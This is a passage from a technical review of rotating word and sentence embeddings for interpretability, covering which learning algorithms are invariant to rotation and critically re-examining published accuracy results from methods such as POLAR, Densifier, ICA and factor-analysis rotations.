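Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, used whole categories of words instead of opposites. They built one new dimension from a 300-dimensional GloVe embedding for each SEMCAT category used in their interpretability score.

For each original dimension, they compared the values of the category's words with those of all other words, using the Bhattacharyya distance. If the means are μ₁ and μ₂ and the standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the distance is

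¼ ln(¼(σ₁²/σ₂² + σ₂²/σ₁² + 2)) + ¼ (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(σ₁² + σ₂²).

The distance grows when the means differ, and also when the category's words are more tightly packed than the rest. Şenel and colleagues scaled the distances into weights that add up to 1 for each category, then made a weight negative where the category's mean was below the general mean. A word's value on the new dimension is the weighted sum of its standardized old values.

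It is questionable to use this distance as a weight. On dimension 133, words about cars average −0.08 and the whole vocabulary averages −0.04, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.35. The distance between the two distributions is 0.164, of which 0.161 comes from the difference in standard deviation. The dimension therefore gets a substantial weight, but the sign of that weight depends on a difference of 0.04 between the means. A weighted sum gives high scores to words far out in one direction, whereas words about cars are in the middle of this dimension.

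The weights still work better than projecting each word onto a category's average vector. Şenel and colleagues derived weights from 60% of each category's words and counted how many of the other 40% reached the top of the new dimension. Even using only the 25 largest weights per category beat the average vectors. Their interpretability scores were 71.3 for the new dimensions, 51.5 for the averages, 12.0 for GloVe and 5.1 for random vectors. These scores are weaker evidence than the word counts, because the new dimensions and the averages were built from the same categories that the score checks. Some dimensions are also broader than their names. For example, "soldier" scores high on jobs, people, pirates and weapons, although none of those lists contains it.

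All the methods above put new axes on existing word vectors. Şenel and colleagues later built concepts in during training, which requires the original text and produces new vectors.

### Sentence embeddings since 2025

Current search systems mostly embed whole sentences, for which the direction between two group averages is just as easy to compute. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) computed this direction for sentiment in recent sentence encoders, using SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Simple classifiers could read a sentence's sentiment from its vector with high accuracy. But the sentiment direction held only 2.4% to 6.7% of the total variance in the four encoders for which the paper gives figures. Sentiment therefore had little influence on cosines, and a search for similar sentences barely separated favourable ones from unfavourable ones.

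Rotating the sentiment direction onto its own axis would not help such a search, because rotation leaves every cosine unchanged. The paper's remedy changes the cosines by design, raising the share of variance to between 85.5% and 96.7%.

Other recent methods name the dimensions of sentence embeddings without rotating them. In *LDIR* (2025), each dimension is the cosine between a sentence and one fixed anchor text. A user can look up the anchor but still has to work out which aspect of it the sentence shares. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, train a sparse autoencoder on an encoder's vectors and match its latents to categories of meaning, grammar and usage. They can then re-rank search results by fixing a latent's value. *TOPol* (2025) keeps Osgood's idea of scales between opposites but looks for the scales in the data, separately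 for each topic, and accepts only those that pass a reproducibility test.

*Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (2025) warns that a single rotation of the whole space "can distort other dimensions". An orthogonal rotation preserves all distances and angles, so the warning can only concern what the other axes mean, and in most embeddings they meant little before the rotation. The paper also objects that one rotation cannot adapt to individual sentences. This is fair, because a rotation that places negation on one axis helps only if negation shifts most sentences in roughly the same direction.

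*The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) expects invertible transformations of finished embeddings to remain important and suggests learning curved ones, which would go beyond rotation. It also warns that word frequency, capital letters and punctuation can dominate the geometry of an embedding. This is compatible with Densifier's poor result for frequency, because a direction can separate common words from rare ones and still fail to rank the 5,000 most common words by frequency.

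## What a rotation must leave unchanged, and what it can change

The effect of a rotation on accuracy depends on whether people only compare the rotated word vectors by cosine, feed them to a model they have already trained, or train a new model on them.

The proof in the first section covers tasks that only compare words. Word-similarity scores, nearest neighbours and analogies such as Madrid − Spain + France stay the same after an orthogonal rotation, apart from rounding errors. If one of these results changes noticeably, either the matrix was not orthogonal or the program has a bug.

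### Building the inverse rotation into a trained model

A trained model expects the old axes, so it would misread rotated vectors. The remedy is to adjust its first layer. Linear classifiers and most neural networks begin by multiplying the word vector x by a matrix of weights A. When xQ replaces x, one replaces A with QᵀA:

(xQ)(QᵀA) = x(QQᵀ)A = xA

The rest of the model receives the same numbers as before, so every prediction stays the same.

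Suppose a layer outputs the second coordinate of each of the four invented words from the first section, so its weights are (0, 1). After the 45-degree turn, the weights become (0.71, −0.71). The output for italy, now at (4.24, 0), is still 4.24 × 0.71 = 3, and the output for chairman, now at (−1.41, 4.24), is still −1 − 3 = −4. The new weights are easier to interpret because the weight for "country" is positive and the weight for "office" is negative.

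This argument holds for any invertible matrix S, not only orthogonal ones. Since (xS)(S⁻¹A) = xA, replacing A with S⁻¹A also compensates for an oblique rotation or whitening.

### Learning algorithms that ignore the axes

A new model trained on the rotated vectors is not guaranteed to make the same predictions, because training may produce different weights. In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) calls a learning algorithm rotationally invariant if rotating both the training examples and the test case never changes the prediction. If the algorithm involves chance, only the probabilities of its predictions must stay the same. Two training runs of a rotationally invariant neural network can therefore differ a little even without a rotation.

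His proof for logistic regression with an L2 penalty builds on the compensation argument. This method chooses the weight vector θ that maximizes the fit to the labels minus a penalty proportional to ‖θ‖². For every θ on the original vectors, Qᵀθ makes the same predictions on the rotated vectors and has the same length, and therefore the same penalty. So if θ is best before the rotation, Qᵀθ is best after it. The proof also works for ridge regression, which is linear regression with the same penalty.

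Support vector machines (SVMs) are also invariant to rotation, because a linear kernel uses only dot products between examples, a radial kernel uses only distances, and a rotation changes neither.

### The L1 penalty

An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and tends to make many of them exactly zero. The weight vector (1, 1)/√2 has an L1 norm of about 1.41. If we turn the axes so that the first one runs along this vector, it becomes (1, 0), with an L1 norm of 1. The predictions are the same, but the penalty is 29% lower, so training may now produce these weights instead of the ones it would have produced before. The difference grows with the number of dimensions. In 300 dimensions, a weight vector of length 1 in a random direction has an L1 norm of about 13.8, compared with 1 if it lies on an axis.

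This can make a large difference to accuracy. Ng proves that if only a few of n dimensions matter, the number of training examples that L1-penalised logistic regression needs grows only with the logarithm of n. He also shows that for any rotationally invariant algorithm, there is a problem with a single relevant dimension where this number grows at least in proportion to n. In his simulation with 100 training examples and one relevant dimension, L1-penalised logistic regression still made few errors when there were 1,000 dimensions in total, while the error rate of the L2 version had risen close to the 50% expected from guessing.

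A rotation that puts sentiment on one axis, as Densifier does, suits an L1 penalty. It could therefore improve an L1 classifier trained on few examples, but it would not improve a ridge classifier. Some of the L1 classifier's gain would come from the labelled words that Densifier used to find the axis.

### Trees and forests

A decision tree splits on one coordinate at a time, such as whether x is greater than 0. Suppose the correct rule is x + y > 0 and the words are spread evenly in all directions. The best single split is either x > 0 or y > 0, and either one classifies 75% of the words correctly. After a 45-degree rotation, the first axis is (x + y)/√2, and one split classifies every word correctly. With more splits, a tree on the old axes can approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase, but it needs more data to place the steps. The same rotation would harm a tree if the correct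 rule were x > 0.

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux measured this harm in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022), using tables whose columns have their own meanings, such as age or weight. Methods based on trees, including random forests, beat neural networks on the original columns, but the order reversed after a random rotation. Only one type of network, the ResNet, kept its accuracy. *TabPFN* (2022) also found that boosted trees were highly sensitive to rotation. The transformer it introduced was less sensitive, but still did better on unrotated data.

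These experiments destroyed meaningful axes, whereas rotating a word embedding is meant to create them. The raw columns of an embedding mean little, so rotating them can do less harm to the accuracy of trees. Whether it improves accuracy depends on the task, because an axis for countries does not help a tree classify film reviews.

Park and colleagues tested their rotated embeddings with SVMs and random forests, using the average vector of the words in each sentence or phrase as input. Rotating the word vectors rotates their average in the same way, so the proof of invariance still holds for the SVMs. It does not cover the random forests, whose scores could change even after an orthogonal rotation.

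| Method | Can an orthogonal rotation change the result? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge or L2-penalised logistic regression | No | The length of the weight vector stays the same |
| SVM with a linear or radial kernel | No | It uses only dot products or distances |
| Neural network trained by gradient descent | Only by chance, if the random starting weights favour no direction | The steps turn with the data |
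| L1-penalised regression | Yes | The sum of absolute weights depends on the axes |
| Decision tree or random forest | Yes | Each split uses one coordinate |
| SVM after scaling each feature to variance 1 | Yes | The scaling factors depend on the axes |
| Neural network trained with Adam | Yes | Each weight has its own step size |

An SVM is invariant to rotation, but scaling each feature first can remove this invariance, and this step is easy to overlook because many people apply it routinely. In the whitening example from the first section, the two axes had variances of 9 and 1, and scaling each feature to variance 1 lowered the cosine of two vectors from 0.8 to 0. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees before scaling, both new axes have variance 5, so scaling divides both coordinates by the same number and the cosine stays at 0.8. An SVM would therefore receive different distances in the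 two cases.

### Optimisers with a step size for each weight

Ng's list of invariant algorithms includes neural networks trained by backpropagation. This is correct for plain gradient descent, but many networks now train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Adam's first update therefore moves every weight equally far. If the gradient is (3, 1), gradient descent moves along the line through (3, 1), while Adam moves along the line through (1, 1). If we turn the axes 45 degrees counterclockwise, the gradient becomes (2.83, −1.41). Adam again moves equally far along both axes, but in the old coordinates it now moves along the line through (1, 0). Gradient descent still moves along the line through (3, 1).

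*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that if you rotate the axes, the path of stochastic gradient descent rotates with them, but Adam's does not. Reordering the axes makes no difference to Adam, and Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, adds that flipping their signs makes no difference either. Of the nine optimisers Singh classifies, gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with one shared step size do not depend on the choice of axes, while Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor do.

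Singh's proofs concern models like skip-gram, whose objective depends only on the product of two matrices. Rotating both starting matrices together can still lead Adam to a different product. In one test, two copies of a transformer initially computed the same function and differed only by such rotations inside their attention layers. After training with Adam, the products that determine attention differed by 56% of their size, but neither solution is necessarily worse.

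It is less clear how much this matters for someone who rotates input vectors. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained small networks to separate one cluster of points in a plane from two others. On the original data, Adam learned a curved boundary close to the best possible one. After they rotated the data by less than 6 degrees, Adam learned a straight boundary that was worse than the one gradient descent learned. But the task has only two dimensions, and earlier researchers designed it to show an advantage of Adam.

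For larger networks, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, ran Adam in randomly rotated coordinates. When they rotated all the weights of a network together, training slowed by 16% for GPT-2 and by 96% for a small image transformer. When they rotated only among the weights leading into the same neuron, they found no significant slowdown. Rotating an embedding is closest to this second case, because it rotates the weights leading into each neuron of the first layer. Adam alone therefore seems unlikely to cause a large effect in practice, though no theorem rules this out.

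### Nonlinear functions inside a network

The compensation argument works because a linear layer comes right after the rotation. It fails if the rotation comes just before a function that acts on each coordinate separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. For example, ReLU turns the points (−2, 1) and (−1, 0) into (0, 1) and (0, 0). A 45-degree counterclockwise rotation first moves the points to (−2.12, −0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71), and ReLU then turns both into (0, 0), so no later layer can separate them.

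Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which invertible matrices one can apply before an activation function and undo with another matrix after it. For ReLU, these matrices reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a positive number. For the sigmoid, only reordering works. GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, allows at most reordering and rescaling, according to *Relative Representations* (2024).

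Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on a five-layer image classifier. They applied a random orthogonal matrix before one of the ReLUs, froze the layers up to that point and trained the later ones for another 50 passes through the data. The classifier lost significantly more accuracy than it did with a random reordering and positive rescaling.

### Normalisation

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, repeatedly normalise their internal vectors. The simplest version, RMSNorm, divides each vector by its length (up to a constant). A rotation passes straight through:

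xQ / ‖xQ‖ = (x / ‖x‖)Q

Many models then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, and the result depends on the choice of axes. With weights (2, 1), the normalised vector for italy, (0.71, 0.71), becomes (1.41, 0.71). If we first turn the axes by 45 degrees, the vector is (1, 0), the weights make it (2, 0), and turning the axes back gives (1.41, 1.41). LayerNorm, an older version of this normalisation, also subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which a rotation generally moves.

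Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, removed both obstacles. Multiplying by the learned weights is a linear step, so they merged it into the matrix of the next layer. Subtracting the mean is linear too, and they merged it into the matrix of the previous layer. What remains is RMSNorm without weights. They then proved that one can rotate a whole transformer without changing its output:

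1. Multiply the embedding table by Q.
2. Multiply the matrix at the entrance of each block by Qᵀ, which undoes the rotation before the block's nonlinear function.
3. Multiply the matrix at the exit of each block by Q, which restores the rotation. If the exit adds a constant vector, rotate that as well.
4. Multiply the final output matrix by Qᵀ.

Each block adds its output to its input, so both must use the same axes, and the same Q must apply throughout. The nonlinear functions receive the same numbers as before, so the method cannot rotate the coordinates they act on. Unlike the argument for a single linear layer, the theorem requires Q to be orthogonal, because an oblique rotation or whitening would change the lengths that RMSNorm divides by.

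### Oblique rotation, whitening and truncation

| Change | Cosines | Trained model with a linear first layer, after compensation | New model with an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal rotation | Same | Same | Same |
| Oblique rotation | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Whitening | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Truncation | Can change | Can change | Can change |

The penalty explains the last column. In the whitening example, the first coordinate of every word shrinks to a third, so a classifier needs three times the weight on it to make the same predictions. This makes the penalty for that weight nine times as high, while the penalty for the second weight stays the same. The classifier will tend to rely less on the first axis, which helps if that axis is mostly noise and hurts if it holds information the classifier needs. Without any penalty, linear and logistic regression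 make the same predictions after any invertible change of axes, if the best solution is unique. An oblique rotation should therefore have little effect on such a classifier when there is plenty of training data and the penalty is weak.

Truncation discards some coordinates, so it has no inverse to build into the next layer. How much information it destroys depends on the axes. If we keep only the first of the old axes in the four-word example, italy and minister both have the value 3, and no model can distinguish them. If we keep only the "country" axis, italy and china both have 4.24, while minister has 0 and chairman has −1.41. A model can then still distinguish countries from offices, but not the two countries from each other.

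To make language models smaller, Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the vectors passed between blocks onto their principal components and deleted the components with the least variance. After losing up to 25% of their parameters, Llama-2 70B and OPT 66B kept 99% of their performance on tasks without further training, and the much smaller Phi-2 kept 90%. The rotation alone leaves every output unchanged, so the whole loss comes from the deletion.

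## Measured accuracy on language tasks

Park and colleagues tested the original skip-gram embedding, its eight rotations and two sparse embeddings on seven language tasks. Three use only cosines: SimLex-999 and two sets of analogies, one semantic (Athens is to Greece as Paris is to France) and one syntactic (run is to running as walk is to walking).

In the other four tasks, a classifier receives the average vector of the words in a text. Depending on the task, it decides whether a sentence from a film review is favourable, which of six types a question belongs to, whether a newsgroup post is about baseball or hockey, or how a three-word noun phrase divides. "Blood pressure medicine", for example, divides into "blood pressure" and "medicine", not "blood" and "pressure medicine". The SimLex-999 column below gives rank correlations with human scores, and the other columns give the share of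 correct answers.

| Vectors | SimLex-999 | Semantic analogies | Syntactic analogies | Film reviews | Question type | Topic | Noun phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.374 | 0.668 | 0.652 | 0.741 | 0.920 | 0.960 | 0.812 |
| Orthogonal quartimax, varimax and factor parsimony | 0.374 | 0.668 | 0.652 | 0.744 | 0.922 | 0.956 | 0.822 |
| Orthogonal parsimax | 0.374 | 0.668 | 0.652 | 0.744 | 0.922 | 0.956 | 0.819 |
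| Oblique quartimax and varimax | 0.422 | 0.673 | 0.624 | 0.755 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.820 |
| Oblique parsimax | 0.421 | 0.671 | 0.623 | 0.752 | 0.932 | 0.956 | 0.826 |
| Oblique factor parsimony | 0.417 | 0.660 | 0.620 | 0.751 | 0.928 | 0.952 | 0.820 |
| Sparse | 0.390 | 0.640 | 0.594 | 0.751 | 0.910 | 0.955 | 0.836 |
| Sparse, no negative values | 0.384 | 0.566 | 0.480 | 0.761 | 0.918 | 0.960 | 0.829 |

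The cosine scores are the same for the original and all four orthogonal rotations, because orthogonal rotation preserves cosines. The classification scores changed slightly. With most of the orthogonal rotations, the classifiers correctly labeled about 5 more of 1,821 review sentences, 1 more of 500 questions, 3 fewer of 796 newsgroup posts and 22 more of 2,227 noun phrases (16 more for parsimax).

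Park and colleagues report no significance test for these scores. A sign test counts only the items that one set of vectors gets right and the other gets wrong, and gives the probability of such a split if each item were a coin flip. Five gains and no losses would happen by chance 6% of the time, so the differences on reviews, questions and topics are too small to rule out chance. The gain of 22 noun phrases could be real, but only if the two sets of vectors differed on fewer than roughly 115 phrases. The published figures don't include the number of phrases on which they differed.

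### Why three rotations scored the same

Quartimax, varimax and factor parsimony scored identically on all four classification tasks. Quartimax and varimax give nearly the same weights to rows and columns, so they may have produced nearly the same axes. But factor parsimony's axes were much harder to read, so quartimax should have scored higher than factor parsimony if readable axes helped the classifiers.

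The scores are hard to reconcile with either classifier that Park and colleagues trained. An SVM gives the same predictions after any rotation, which would explain why the scores for the three rotations agree, but the scores for the original vectors should then agree with them too. A random forest depends on the axes, so its scores could change after rotation, but they would almost certainly also differ between quartimax and factor parsimony.

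Most likely, something other than the rotation changed in all the rotated tables. It may have been the length of the word vectors. Programs for factor analysis often scale every row to length 1 before rotating and undo the scaling afterwards. If the scaling was not undone, all cosines would stay the same, and so would analogies computed in the usual way from vectors of length 1, but sentence averages would change. For example, the average of (3, 0) and (0, 1) points along (3, 1), but after scaling, both words count equally and the average points along (1, 1). This is a guess that could be tested by training the same classifiers on randomly rotated vectors. If they also classified 22 more noun phrases correctly, the gain would have nothing to do with concepts.

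### Oblique rotations and sparse vectors

The oblique rotations changed the scores more, raising some and lowering others. Oblique quartimax and varimax raised the SimLex-999 correlation from 0.374 to 0.422 and got about 44 more of the 8,869 semantic analogies right. They also got about 300 fewer of the 10,675 syntactic analogies right, a drop far larger than chance would explain. In the classification tasks, they correctly classified about 25 more review sentences, 6 more questions and 18 more noun phrases, but 4 fewer newsgroup posts.

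Readable axes do not explain the SimLex-999 gain either. Oblique factor parsimony reached a correlation of 0.417, although its axes were less readable than those of the original embedding, as measured by distance ratio. Park and colleagues found that raising κ, the weight of the column part, from 0 to 1 made the oblique axes much harder to read, but the correlation stayed between 0.417 and 0.422. The gain must come from something that all the oblique rotations share, presumably the way they change distances.

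One of the two sparse embeddings scores highest on film reviews and noun phrases, and ties with the original for first place on topics. For expressiveness, then, the table does not support the abstract's claim that the rotated vectors outperform both the original and the sparse vectors "for interpretability and expressiveness tasks". Park and colleagues are more careful in their discussion, where they call the rotated vectors "quite close" to the sparse ones, which have ten times as many dimensions. The sparse vectors do clearly worse on analogies. Park and colleagues say that GloVe shows a similar pattern but do not print its scores for these tasks.

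### Antonym scales

POLAR replaces the 300 dimensions with 1,468 scales between antonyms. This is not an orthogonal rotation, so all its scores can change. Mathew and colleagues tested it on word2vec vectors trained on news and GloVe vectors trained on web pages. For news topics and noun phrases, they tried several classifiers and reported the test accuracy of the one that did best on separate validation data. For question types and film reviews, they reported the best accuracy of any classifier. Choosing by test accuracy, as they did for the reviews, tends to inflate scores slightly.

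| Task | word2vec | After POLAR | GloVe | After POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.947 | 0.922 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| Atheism or Christianity | 0.812 | 0.849 | 0.876 | 0.852 |
| IBM or Mac | 0.737 | 0.717 | 0.804 | 0.802 |
| Noun phrases | 0.792 | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.757 |
| Question type | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| Distinguishing attributes | 0.639 | 0.628 | 0.633 | 0.638 |
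| Analogies | 0.740 | 0.704 | 0.751 | 0.727 |
| Film reviews | 0.816 | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.818 |

The sixth task is to judge whether a property, such as red, distinguishes one thing from another, such as an apple from a banana. POLAR lowered five of the eight scores for word2vec and four for GloVe. Some of the changes are tiny, such as 2 of 500 questions for word2vec, but the loss on analogies is larger, at 3.6 percentage points, or about 700 of 19,544 questions.

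On religion, POLAR classified about 27 more of the 717 test articles correctly with word2vec and about 17 fewer with GloVe. The antonyms were nearly the same in both cases, so the scales between them don't generally help or hurt accuracy on this topic.

The split between word2vec and GloVe is even clearer in nine tests of word similarity. POLAR lowered eight of the nine correlations for word2vec, with the largest drop on the part of WordSim-353 that scores relatedness, from 0.635 to 0.554. For GloVe, it raised seven of the nine, including SimLex-999, from 0.374 to 0.455. The other two fell slightly, although the paper says that POLAR "consistently outperforms" the original GloVe vectors. Gains of this size need not come from the meaning of the antonyms. Carrington and colleagues raised GloVe's correlation on the full WordSim-353 by 0.078 just by stretching its columns, and POLAR raised it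 by 0.087. Replacing the antonyms with random pairs of words would show how much of the gain comes from the change in geometry alone.

Mathew and colleagues found that POLAR can use fewer scales and still come close to the original vectors' accuracy. About 400 scales were enough on most tasks and about 200 for film reviews, but analogies needed close to 600. The original vectors have 300 dimensions, so POLAR's vectors are still no shorter on most tasks.

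### Four dimensions for sentiment

The classifiers described so far received the whole vector. Park and colleagues suggest that readable axes would let people remove the dimensions a task does not need, but they left this to later work. Rothe and colleagues had already tried reducing dimensions this way with Densifier, which learns a rotation that collects sentiment in a few chosen dimensions.

A convolutional network, which processes runs of two to five words at a time, classified English tweets and Czech film reviews as positive, negative or neutral. The network received either the full 400-dimensional word vectors or only the 40 or 4 dimensions that Densifier had reserved for sentiment.

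| Dimensions | English tweets, accuracy | Examples per second | Czech reviews, accuracy | Examples per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.666 | 4 | 0.803 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.662 | 85 | 0.803 | 24 |
| 4 | 0.646 | 178 | 0.771 | 83 |

With 40 dimensions, training was more than 20 times as fast and accuracy hardly changed, with no significant difference in either language by a sign test. With four dimensions, accuracy dropped by 2.0 points on the tweets, which was not significant, and by 3.2 points on the Czech reviews, or roughly 290 more mistakes in about 9,100 test reviews. The Czech result contradicts Rothe and colleagues' conclusion that "information is preserved" in a space 100 times smaller, and the non-significant drop on the tweets is not evidence that nothing was lost.

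At every embedding size, the network also received features for each word that included scores from sentiment lexicons, so part of the 0.646 may come from the lexicons. The experiment did not include a run without embeddings, which would show how much the four dimensions add, or one with 40 unrotated dimensions, which would show how much the rotation adds. The speed would be the same for any 40 dimensions. Because Densifier had learned its axes from sentiment labels, the experiment does not show how the same four dimensions would do on another task, such as telling baseball from hockey.

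### The largest components of each word

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared several sets of axes without choosing a task in advance. For each word, they kept the k components with the largest absolute values, set the rest to zero, and tested the result on 14 kinds of analogies and six lists of word pairs scored for similarity. They counted an analogy as solved if the right word was among the ten nearest words, which is more lenient than the usual rule that it must be the nearest. The table gives average accuracy on analogies, then average rank correlation on similarity.

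| Axes | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not whitened: original | 0.00 / 0.08 | 0.13 / 0.20 | 0.54 / 0.46 | 0.62 / 0.48 |
| Not whitened: PCA | 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.19 / 0.27 | 0.57 / 0.46 | 0.62 / 0.48 |
| Not whitened: best factor-analysis rotation | 0.11 / 0.19 | 0.29 / 0.34 | 0.57 / 0.46 | 0.62 / 0.48 |
| Not whitened: ICA | 0.18 / 0.21 | 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.47 | 0.62 / 0.48 |
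| Whitened: ZCA | 0.00 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.17 | 0.48 / 0.43 | 0.54 / 0.45 |
| Whitened: PCA | 0.02 / 0.06 | 0.13 / 0.20 | 0.48 / 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.45 |
| Whitened: varimax | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.45 |
| Whitened: ICA | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.52 / 0.44 | 0.54 / 0.45 |

When all 300 components are kept, the four whitened versions have identical scores, and so do the four unwhitened ones, because the versions within each group differ only by a rotation and both tests use only dot products, which rotation preserves. Whitening lowered accuracy on analogies from 0.62 to 0.54 and the correlation on similarity from 0.48 to 0.45. Applying ICA's rotation to the unwhitened vectors gives ICA's axes without this loss.

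The choice of axes matters most when few components remain. With ten components per word, accuracy on the analogies was 41% for the unwhitened ICA vectors, about two-thirds of the full vectors' accuracy, and 13% for the original axes. With 100 components, the figures were 58% and 54%. The results for k = 1 are less meaningful than they seem, because a word with a single component can only point in one of 600 directions, two for each axis. Large groups of words then become indistinguishable, and the accuracy depends partly on how the program orders ties.

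The four factor-analysis rotations also differed on unwhitened vectors. With ten components, parsimax solved 29% of the analogies, quartimax 24%, varimax 22% and factor parsimony 20%. Parsimax also had the best distance ratio among Park and colleagues' orthogonal rotations of skip-gram, and factor parsimony had the worst. So more readable axes seem to concentrate a word's meaning in fewer components, even though they make no difference to the full vector. For each k, Yamagiwa and colleagues compared ICA with whichever of the four rotations had done best on the same tests. This slightly favours the factor-analysis rotations, but ICA still did better on average.

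Accuracy fell much more for some kinds of analogies than for others. For capitals of well-known countries, it fell from 0.98 with the full vectors to 0.94 with ten unwhitened ICA components. It fell from 0.99 to 0.89 for nationality adjectives, from 0.52 to 0.26 for past tenses, and from 0.22 to 0.05 for turning adjectives into adverbs. This is probably because being a country accounts for much of the vector for "italy", whereas tense accounts for little of the vector for "walked" and is lost when only ten components are kept.

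Each word keeps its own ten axes. For example, "ferrari" may keep [cars] and [italian] while "sushi" keeps [japanese] and [dishes], so the table still has 300 columns. These experiments do not show that the same ten axes would be enough for a whole vocabulary.

### Merging neighbouring axes

In *Axis Tour*, Yamagiwa and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions for all words at once. They placed related ICA axes next to each other, divided the sequence into equal groups, and replaced each group with a weighted sum of its axes. Each axis was weighted in proportion to the cube root of its skewness, so axes with more one-sided distributions got more weight. Going from 300 dimensions to 100, for example, means merging three neighbouring axes at a time, so the axes for laws, courts and lawsuits might become a single legal axis.

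The shortened GloVe vectors were tested on 30 analogy tasks, eight similarity tasks and six tasks that sort words into categories. The merged axes matched or outperformed PCA, POLAR and unmerged ICA axes at most vector sizes. The comparison puts PCA at somewhat of a disadvantage because its components were whitened, which gives the weakest remaining component as much influence as the strongest. A comparison with unwhitened PCA would be more informative.

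*SCDTour* (2025) applies the same idea to finding words whose meaning has changed over time. It notes that more interpretable embeddings often perform worse on this task, but reports that merging ICA axes preserves performance.

### Current text embeddings

Newer encoders turn whole texts into vectors, often with thousands of dimensions. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) shortened such vectors by keeping only the first d dimensions. Because some encoders are trained to put the most important information first, the paper also tested keeping d randomly chosen dimensions. This did not materially change the results, and using PCA did not change the general trends.

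If the information in a rotated embedding is spread evenly over its coordinates, a random sample of d coordinates gives a fair estimate of every cosine, with a typical error of at most about 1/√d, or 0.05 for 400 dimensions. Good accuracy after dropping most dimensions is therefore weak evidence that the remaining ones were well chosen, unless they are more accurate than a random selection of the same size.

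Embeddings with readable dimensions can still be less accurate. In *LDIR*, each dimension measures similarity to a fixed anchor text. Its search results scored 45.57 with 200 dimensions and 46.68 with 500 on nDCG@10, which rewards placing relevant documents high among the first ten. Both scores beat the 43.23 of BM25, a standard method based on matching words, but the encoder used to compute the vectors scored 56.19 with its own 1,024 dimensions. On another group of tasks, *LDIR* scored 82.82, slightly above the 82.31 of an OpenAI encoder from 2022. Because *LDIR* is not a rotation and has fewer dimensions than its encoder, its lower search scores are weak evidence of how a rotation would affect accuracy.

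Current work on compression also uses rotation, but to spread variance over all the coordinates rather than to match single ones to concepts. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) shortens text embeddings with PCA and then quantizes them, storing each coordinate in only a few bits. PCA gives the coordinates very unequal scales, which makes coarse rounding work badly. For one encoder, gte-Qwen2, keeping more principal components sometimes made the results worse. A random rotation after PCA evens out the scales. The comparison suggests that this can help when only a few bits are available, although the results then depend somewhat on the rotation drawn.

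The four invented words from the first section show why such rounding may work poorly on readable axes. Suppose we keep only the sign of each coordinate and count zero as positive. On the old axes, italy and china become (+, +) while minister and chairman become (+, −), so the two groups remain distinct. On the "country" and "office" axes, italy, china and minister all become (+, +), and only chairman differs, at (−, +). Rotation doesn't change the cosines between the original vectors, but it can change the cosines between the rounded ones.

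Accuracy with the full set of axes also does not show what any single axis represents. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) uses partial least squares, a form of regression, to find a few directions in an embedding that help to predict an outcome. It then applies varimax to make those directions easier to interpret. The rotation does not change the share of variance that the directions explain together, so a significance test of the whole set remains valid. The paper gives no separate test for a single rotated axis. One of its simulations used two directions and included a second influence on the outcome, at an angle to the main one. The second varimax axis helped to predict new data, but it matched the direction of that second influence hardly better than a random axis would.

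## Rotation in image, image-text and language models

Rotating a word embedding loses nothing because its axes are arbitrary, but the axes inside a neural network are not always arbitrary. An image classifier turns a photograph into a vector at each layer, and the coordinates of these vectors are called units. Some units respond to recognisable things, such as table lamps or bicycle wheels, without any rotation, so rotating their layer could make it harder to interpret.

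### Rotating a classifier away from its own axes

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested two possible explanations for the readable units in AlexNet, an early image classifier they had trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. One explanation was that almost any direction in the network's space matches some concept, so single units are not special. An earlier study had supported this view, finding random combinations of units as interpretable as the units themselves. The other explanation was that training settles on particular axes that match concepts.

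To measure how readable a layer is, they assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. They scored each unit as follows:

1. Find the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the images.
2. Mark the regions where it exceeds that value.
3. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labelled by the area that is either marked or labelled.
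4. If the best result is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

A layer's score is the number of different concepts it detects. The threshold of 0.04 is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. In the last convolutional layer, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units that people could interpret, compared with 91% of the labels that people had written.

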